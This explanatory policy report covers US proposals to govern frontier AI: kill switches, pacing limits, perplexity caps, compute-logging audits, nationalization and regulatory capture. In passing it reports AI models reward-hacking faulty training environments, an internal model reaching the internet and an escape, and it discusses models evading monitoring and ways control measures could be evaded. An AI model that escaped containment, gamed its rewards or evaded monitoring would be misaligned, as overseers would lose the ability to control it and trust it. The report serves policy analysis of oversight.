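The July FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has lost its original coalition. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he hasn't joined her revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place and so drops the single national standard that he and Franklin had promised. The revised bill will have a better chance in a Democratic House than the July one would have had, but a worse chance with Republican senators.

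MONITOR has no Republican sponsor. Schiff led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial, so the president is unlikely to sign a licensing law that Schiff sponsored, even one that closely resembles the administration's own practice. The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, including Maloy, a Utah Republican. But it would require the most from developers and from the government's small testing staff, and one Republican sponsor in the House leaves it far short of the 60 votes it would need in the Senate. Anthropic's draft was only a text for discussion, and the company is rewriting it.

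An emergency power by itself has the best chance of passing. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue." Senator John Kennedy, also a Republican, announced a kill switch bill in September. At that time, none of the Senate's AI bills had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republicans now have a harder time arguing that no such power should exist, because of the break-ins and because the administration has already switched off one model.

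California may be the first to adopt the power to block a model. Newsom's November proposals include emergency shutdowns, and Democrats hold large majorities in the state legislature. Anthropic's October draft would have prevented states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it doesn't list shutdown orders.

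## Should the law limit how fast developers advance?

Some developers, legislators and researchers want rules on the development of new models, as well as a power to block models that already exist. Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

Suppose outsiders need 60 days to test a new model properly and a developer finishes one every six months. The testers have about four months to spare. If the developer's models start doing most of the research and the interval falls to 45 days, the developer will finish the next model before outsiders have finished testing the last one, and will have used the last one to build it. A rule on release wouldn't prevent this, because the developer can use the model internally without releasing it.

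Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. In November, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, published evidence consistent with this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A model that is good at research doesn't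 automatically speed up a company's progress, though, since experiments still take chips and time.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain the change. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models and of large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

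The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's more recent acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's. Anthropic's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024. If AI researchers had added a second doubling, the industry's trend should now be about four times as steep as the original, but each company's rate has doubled only once. The blogger admits that the data are sparse.

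OpenAI's pretraining figures are harder to explain this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so its late arrival can't account for that jump. Bigger training runs or better data might explain it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. This evidence justifies making companies measure how much AI contributes to their research, but it is too limited to estimate that contribution reliably.

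### What the proposals would limit

The mildest proposal would only require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published this framework in October, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its value would depend on what companies had to report. For example, an official who learned that AI wrote 90% of a company's code would still know little about who decides which experiments to run.

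The SAFE AI Act draft goes much further. Besides limiting how fast capabilities grow, officials could limit the inputs to development and require human oversight of the process. Computing power is the obvious input to limit because it is the easiest to count, but a fixed limit might not have stopped recent progress. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had assumed it used many more. A cap at California's threshold would have allowed those models.

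Amodei wants the law to require a developer that has trained a model more capable than any before it to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Anthropic's version would then add 84 days in total, and the legal version would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Only the legal version comes near the year or two that Amodei says he wants.

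Lorica has a different objection to waiting periods that require months of public use first. Ordinary customers' use may never reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. He accepts short delays for safety testing, which suggests that the wait should depend on completing particular tests instead of on a set number of months.

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't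 set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it. The proposal does suggest perplexity as a measure.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Testers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

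loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* gives the minimum as 1, which a model would score if it predicted every token with certainty. Here are two invented models predicting the rest of a sentence that begins with "The."

| Next word | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| buried | 0.125 | 0.25 |
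| its | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| bone | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| **Loss** | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| **Perplexity** | 4 | 2 |

On average, Model A is as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely words, and Model B as someone guessing between two.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure a week before Altman and Brockman. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that other training methods mostly draw on intelligence that models gain by learning to predict text. Loss has also stayed useful as models have become too capable for many ordinary tests. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to continue.

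Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but listed three drawbacks of loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't register what a model learns afterward, in reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

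| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. These losses are in OpenAI's own units, so nobody can compare them directly with Anthropic's.

The measure is also easy to game, because a developer can stay within the limit by deliberately worsening its model's score. If Model B's maker trained it to give "bone" a probability of one in a million, its perplexity on that sentence would jump from 2 to about 56, although the model would be no less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never produces the letter Z, whose perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that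 letter. An auditor would spot that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a developer had chosen an unusual training objective or dataset in order to worsen the score.

Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. A flawed training environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

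These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but that is not quite what Pachocki proposed. He had already acknowledged as a difficulty that perplexity does not account for later training. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would still welcome the limit as a first standard that developers could amend. But they think further training may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a developer could obey the limit and still build the kind of system it was meant to delay.

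A cap also lets improvements in training methods accumulate unused. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every six months, developers would need only an eighth as much after an 18-month cap. A developer that broke the cap, or waited for it to end, could then make a large advance at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods, although officials would find this research much harder to observe than a training run.

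Besides loss, Kaplan would track three things: a finished model's overall ability, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. This list is better because it includes the danger itself, but it is also harder to turn into a limit. METR has had difficulty measuring the relevant abilities. The same problem would affect any cap on capability growth, including one under the SAFE draft, and a law that relied on outdated tests would permit almost anything.

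### Can a statute define recursive self-improvement?

A law against recursive self-improvement would have to define what it forbids. Lorica asks whether it would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, and whether it would cover letting the agent run experiments and select the best results. He distinguishes a single, bounded improvement from an improvement to the process of making further improvements. The table applies three possible legal tests to five cases.

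| What the AI does | Does AI help build AI? | Does it improve the process of improvement? | Does AI decide what to try next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes lines of training code for an engineer to check | Yes | No | No |
| Rewrites training software so that every future run takes 20% less time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs 1,000 experiments that a researcher designed and selects the best results | Yes | Arguably | No |
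| Chooses and runs its own experiments, but staff approve the final training run | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the final run |
| Does the same and starts training its successor without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban using the first test would outlaw ordinary programming tools. The second test is close to Lorica's distinction, but it covers faster software that an engineer has read and understood, which hardly anyone fears. The third comes closest to the danger, though a company could evade it by adding a human approver. An employee who approves 200 of an agent's proposals in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each. A requirement for human oversight, such as the one in the SAFE draft, would need to specify what the person must understand and have time to check.

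A law could instead limit the computing power that a company uses to make models more capable, which would avoid having to define self-improvement. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition of the work such a law would cover. Restricting that work should slow progress, companies should not be able to evade the definition by relabeling what they do, and it should be simple enough for experts to agree on most cases. Westover and Sheffield accept that some cases will be unclear, and would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

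That tolerance for error suits a budget better than a ban. If an official wrongly counts a safety experiment against a budget, the company loses a little computing power, but under a ban the same mistake could make the experiment illegal. A sensible law would set different duties for different kinds of work. Companies could report the middle three kinds, test a model before letting it choose its own experiments, and be banned only from starting to train a successor without a person's informed approval. A legislature could write that law without deciding exactly where recursive self-improvement begins.

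### What a halt involves

OpenAI has stopped some of its development twice this year. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got limited internet access through a network misconfiguration, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

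The company used the time to repair its containment. It cut off live internet access for its most advanced training, added layers of isolation and used its strongest models to attack the defenses. It now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An official who ordered a stop would depend on a system like this, so a law should require developers to build and test one beforehand.

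Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost." They have an interest in saying so, since they want rules for their rivals too. Investors may be less worried. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its 14-day wait and the delay to its next model's pretraining, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

These halts were also easy to end, because engineers could tell when they had fixed the network. A developer that stopped until people could "understand and monitor" its models would have no such obvious end point. And 11 days is too short to show what happens to staff, idle chips and commercial commitments during a halt of many months.

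### Checking compliance

An outsider can see when a company releases a model but not when it starts using one for research. Amodei therefore treats evaluators who work inside the company as the main way to verify any promise about the pace of development. METR's staff have begun working as evaluators at Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what inspectors could check. Each company would log every job its chips run, with details such as the user, the model and the chip-hours. The company would then publish how much of its computing power went to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when the company slows down, and serving customers takes 51%. Inspectors could also use the logs to check whether staff had used a new model for research during a waiting period.

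Dean and Larsen concede that a determined cheater could evade simple logging, but they think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with 500,000 chips could hide the work of 30,000 and exceed a 20% allowance, or 100,000 chips, by almost a third. That error would be acceptable if the goal were a large slowdown, but not if the law depended on a precise limit.

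### Agreements between rivals

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train better models for six months, their customers would have to keep using older ones, and none of the three companies would need to worry about losing customers to the other two. Such an agreement may be illegal even if the companies have good motives. In 1978, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense.

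A company may decide on its own to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. It may also publish its perplexity scores, though sharing plans for future models would be riskier. Legal problems arise when each company stops because the others have promised to stop, yet that mutual assurance is what makes a common limit attractive. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

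A statute limiting the pace of development would be the cleanest way to avoid antitrust problems, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Congress could also exempt a narrow agreement between developers from antitrust law, with officials supervising it. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defense, but using it for an open-ended limit on AI research would stretch the Act.

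### Developers outside the rule

A federal law would bind every developer in the United States, including any that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But the American lead over China would limit how long a slowdown could last. Methods that American companies had discovered but were not allowed to use could also leak or be stolen, and would then help developers that hadn't slowed down.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He points to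 one small step in cooperation, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

Lifland's plan depends on the Chinese government responding to an American pause, and nobody knows whether it would. Whether or not it did, an American developer would lose little of its lead by reporting how much of its research is done by AI, or by testing a model for a few weeks before letting it choose experiments.

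## Should the state own or direct frontier development?

Testing requirements, emergency orders and limits on the pace of research all leave private companies in charge of building frontier models. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that this wouldn't last. Part IV of his *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expected the leading developers to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

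As of December 2026, there is no public sign of such a project. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI hacked critical systems on its own. The alarm over Mythos fits that part of his forecast fairly well, but the White House has responded by reviewing private models and asking their makers for promises.

Nationalization is still more commonly discussed than it used to be. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize." In October, the journalist Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs shouldn't control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the Energy Department prepare options "including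 potential nationalization" in case superintelligence seems likely. Sam Altman said early this year that nationalization didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory," according to Futurism.

### Six degrees of state control

The table runs from the least state control to the most. A contract or statute could change many of the entries.

| | Who decides what to train? | Who owns the model weights? | Who bears the losses? |
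|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing power | Researchers and startups that win time on the machines | Usually they do | Taxpayers, up to the cost of the program |
| Government shares in developers | Company managers, unless the public holding is large or carries a veto | The company | All shareholders, including the public |
| Government-sponsored consortium | A joint board of companies and officials | The members, as their contract provides | Companies and taxpayers, in negotiated shares |
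| Contractor-run national laboratory | An agency sets the mission and a contractor manages the work | The government | Taxpayers |
| Single national project | A director who answers to the president | The government, or a venture it controls | Mostly taxpayers |
| Full nationalization | Officials, for every frontier developer | The government | Taxpayers, who must also pay the former owners |

The order is rough because ownership and the number of projects are separate choices. A state could own several developers and let them compete. The United States did this with nuclear weapons, opening a second laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

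### Public computing power

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the largest current federal effort of this kind. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, their scientific data and AI in one system, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, describes it as a $5 billion effort and reports that two nuclear weapons laboratories will lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion and critical minerals. The first year's cohort had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that the mission's chief, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office is diverting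 other research funds to it.

Genesis may help scientists greatly, but it gives the government no say over what OpenAI or Google trains. A program that competed with them would cost far more. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill that died in Congress, would have spent $2.4 billion a year for five years on public models, data and infrastructure. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion in 2026 alone, more than the bill's five-year total of $12 billion.

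### Shares in developers

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. Neither OpenAI nor the White House has announced a deal since. An agreement would probably need an act of Congress, because the law that the government used to acquire 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 doesn't cover AI developers.

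Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 18 June would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation. They would vote the shares and could block decisions they thought harmful. Euronews (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he supported the principle but not the 50% figure.

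These proposals differ greatly as safety measures because a government that owned half of a company could stop a training run, while one that owned 5% would have too few votes to do so. A small holding can still bring control if it carries special rights. The U.S. government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant closures. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether officials would seek similar terms from AI companies.

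The promised income is doubtful. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that a 5% annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. The other shareholders, who would own the other half of the stock, would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, more than ten times OpenAI's revenue. The senator's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value. The public would have paid nothing for the stock, but people who had come to count on the payments would still lose them.

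A government that owned shares in a developer would also be reluctant to regulate it. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and an order suspending its newest model cuts its share price by 10%. The government would lose $5 billion on a 5% stake and $50 billion on a 50% stake. Voters would lose money too if the shares funded their dividends or, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly prefers, the government-seeded savings accounts named after President Trump. The Decoder adds that a shareholder government has a direct incentive to rescue a failing company with public money. Sanders's bill would ban using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could repeal the ban.

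The one good safety argument for public shares is that a fund that owned half of every developer would gain little when one took customers from another, so it would have less reason than private owners to let them race. This argument works only if the fund owns shares in all the leading developers and votes those shares. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone meets neither condition, and it still creates a smaller version of the conflict of interest. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration.

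### Consortiums, laboratories and buyouts

Aschenbrenner's forecast is closest to a consortium that becomes a single project. He expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the developers, the cloud companies and the government. He doubts that AI researchers would become government employees.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes public laboratories instead, but only if the two companies fail financially. The government would run their research like the national laboratories, with closer oversight by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or electricity utilities. The laboratories could then publish how their models work and stop repeating each other's training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate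 public AI laboratories, though none was among the seven frontier developers that Sexton listed in May.

Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service, so many researchers would probably leave for better-paid jobs. Schneier and Sanders accept this, and it would matter less after a crash. But no crash has come, and in June Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter.

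Nationalizing a healthy company would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War, so a president would need authorization from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair payment for property the government takes. Buying a single developer for $1 trillion would cost 200 times as much as the Genesis Mission.

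### The case for a single project

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify a government project. He expects China's spies to make stealing model weights their top priority, and he doubts a private company could stop them. Stopping them would take severe vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and eventually government protection of the data centers. Anthropic made a similar point when it dropped its pause commitment.

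A merger would also remove rival developers' incentive to cut testing. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a $10 billion market, an owner of both would earn $10 billion by testing fully and only $2 billion if both cut their tests. Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for somebody to build a dangerous system. If five developers each had an independent 2% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one would lose control would be almost 10%. A single project would reduce that overall risk only if its own risk were lower, which might not be true of a larger, more hurried effort.

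The democratic argument for state control is that an elected government should command a technology that might decide wars. Aschenbrenner compares leaving superintelligence with a chief executive to giving him a nuclear arsenal. He trusts courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders more than companies' own governance structures, which "collapsed the first time they were tested." He also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI sped up its own development, because leaders would have to make life-or-death decisions using ambiguous data.

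The answer depends largely on how powerful AI becomes and how soon. Even Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks it would be better than letting startups improvise.

### Why one project could be worse

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the small research group Forethought, is the most careful analysis of the question. It concludes that merging Western AGI development into one project is "probably net bad," mainly because it would concentrate power, though Forethought calls this a very uncertain guess.

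Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, regulation could restrain racing between separate companies, and competition sometimes makes developers safer because they examine each other's systems.

The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a larger bureaucracy could slow American development. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to stop when stopping mattered most.

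*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a more alarming reason against an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that China would see the project as a bid for lasting dominance and might sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centers. The three expect such threats to deter any state from racing for superintelligence, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attack. This theory is speculative, since a government might not detect a rival's breakthrough in time. But a single national project would be easier to identify as a target than several commercial developers.

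Forethought doubts the security argument for a similar reason. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. That would bring much of the benefit Aschenbrenner wants without a merger, and Congress could try it first.

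Outside scrutiny would also suffer. Rivals, customers and independent researchers all examine today's models, and last summer's break-ins became public partly because the victims were free to talk about them. A secret project could classify a similar escape. It would also leave no outside supplier to resist the government, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models and barring the project from political lobbying, but notes that officials could later reverse these rules, whereas competition forces companies to check each other. A single project would also make it easier for a small group to misuse AI to seize power.

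Finally, the federal government is short of people who understand frontier models, as CAISI's staffing problems show. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown on a small scale that governments can build expertise quickly in an emergency, but running a frontier laboratory is a far larger job than testing its models.

### How well does the Manhattan Project fit?

People who want a state AI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The University of California ran its Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated its plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. The project resembles Aschenbrenner's joint venture in relying on organizations outside the federal government.

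In 1942 the expertise needed to build an atomic bomb belonged mostly to university physicists, many of them refugees from Europe, and no company had a bomb program for the Army to take over. Today a handful of developers employ the people who know how to train frontier models. Those people can resign, and many are foreign nationals, whom a secret project might exclude.

Secrecy would also achieve less for AI than it did for the atomic bomb. Physicists had published the basic science of fission by 1939, but a country still needed enormous plants to make the bomb's fuel. A thief who copies model weights, by contrast, can run them on ordinary data center chips. Even the Manhattan Project failed to keep its design secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed it to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 closely followed the American one. Chinese developers are only months behind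 the American leaders, so even perfect secrecy would protect a much shorter lead than the United States had with the bomb.

The largest difference is that AI already has a civilian market. Nobody sold nuclear power in 1942. The first large American nuclear plant for civilian electricity opened in 1957, and Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents that year because private insurers would not cover enough of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in more than $80 billion a year. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses after the dangerous period, as Boeing turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner. But customers' payments already help fund AI research, and a project that withdrew its models from sale would have to replace that money.

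He would also bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and cites as precedent the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. That precedent should worry allies, because Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946, and the British then built their own bomb. Washington's export letter of June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models just as abruptly.

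### When one agency both promotes and regulates

After the war, Congress gave the nuclear program to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. At first the government owned all the fissile material and the plants that made it. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build reactors and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it.

The two jobs conflicted. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. The commission kept licensing plants under interim rules, and hearings in 1972 revealed that some of its experts doubted those rules. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

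Separation can also make a regulator too cautious, and many critics think this happened to the new commission. That risk seems worth taking for frontier AI, because revenue already gives the companies ample reason to build.

Current proposals would repeat the old arrangement. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put model testing in the Energy Department, which also runs the Genesis Mission, so officials might have to judge models that their own department's projects rely on. The main bills that would let the government block a dangerous model give that power to the Commerce Secretary. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, supports a sovereign wealth fund with shares in AI companies, according to a Semafor report that Fortune (2026) cites. If the government acquires shares, an independent fund should hold them under published voting rules, and the officials who can halt a model should have no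 part in managing the fund.

A state laboratory would need an outside inspector even more than a private laboratory does, because an agency rarely punishes itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license most of the Energy Department's weapons sites. In 1988 Congress created a separate safety board to oversee them, but the board can only make recommendations. An AI inspector with the same powers could warn the public about a government training run but couldn't stop it.

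## How can capture and abuse of power be prevented?

When a government tests, blocks or buys frontier models, developers may influence its decisions to serve their own interests, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Officials may also use their control over AI against rivals, critics or voters.

Closeness between officials and developers makes both capture and abuse of power easier. Suppose a developer wants quick clearance for a new model, and the official handling the request wants help with an election. The official does a light review, and the developer gives the official's party early access to the model. The developer has captured the review, the official has abused it, and neither has a reason to tell anyone. Such a deal would be hard to spot in Washington today because the White House hasn't published the rules for its reviews.

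### What counts as capture?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, a company that successfully lobbies for a good law has captured the government.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a policy counts as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. If legislators drop an audit requirement, for example, that is capture only if the audits would have served the public interest and the legislators acted because developers lobbied them, rather than through their own misjudgment. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs a view of what good policy would have been, and people disagree about that. The experts interviewed for the paper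 named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies seek strict rules that keep newcomers out. David Sacks fears that licensing would have this effect. But only three of the interviews touched on competition, and one expert thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts worried more that industry influence would produce weak rules or none.

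### What did the experts report?

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the main results, including two counts from their published abstract.

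| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research that suits the company |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Legislators wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
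| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funding candidates who oppose regulation |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. The counts measure which channels experts noticed, not how much any channel changed a law. The list may have prompted some answers, and the researchers found some participants through people they knew. The study is nearly three years old, and experts would probably put donations higher today.

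*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were shaping the public debate and evading or stretching the law. The study is less informative about capture despite its size, partly because it defines capture more broadly than Wei does. A company can break a privacy law without influencing the people who write it. News articles also favor scandals. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs, which makes it hard to justify their view that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

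### Money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Their lobbying spending in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded the full-year budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

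Older technology companies have bigger lobbying operations than Anthropic and OpenAI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on data centers, so only part of the money concerns frontier safety.

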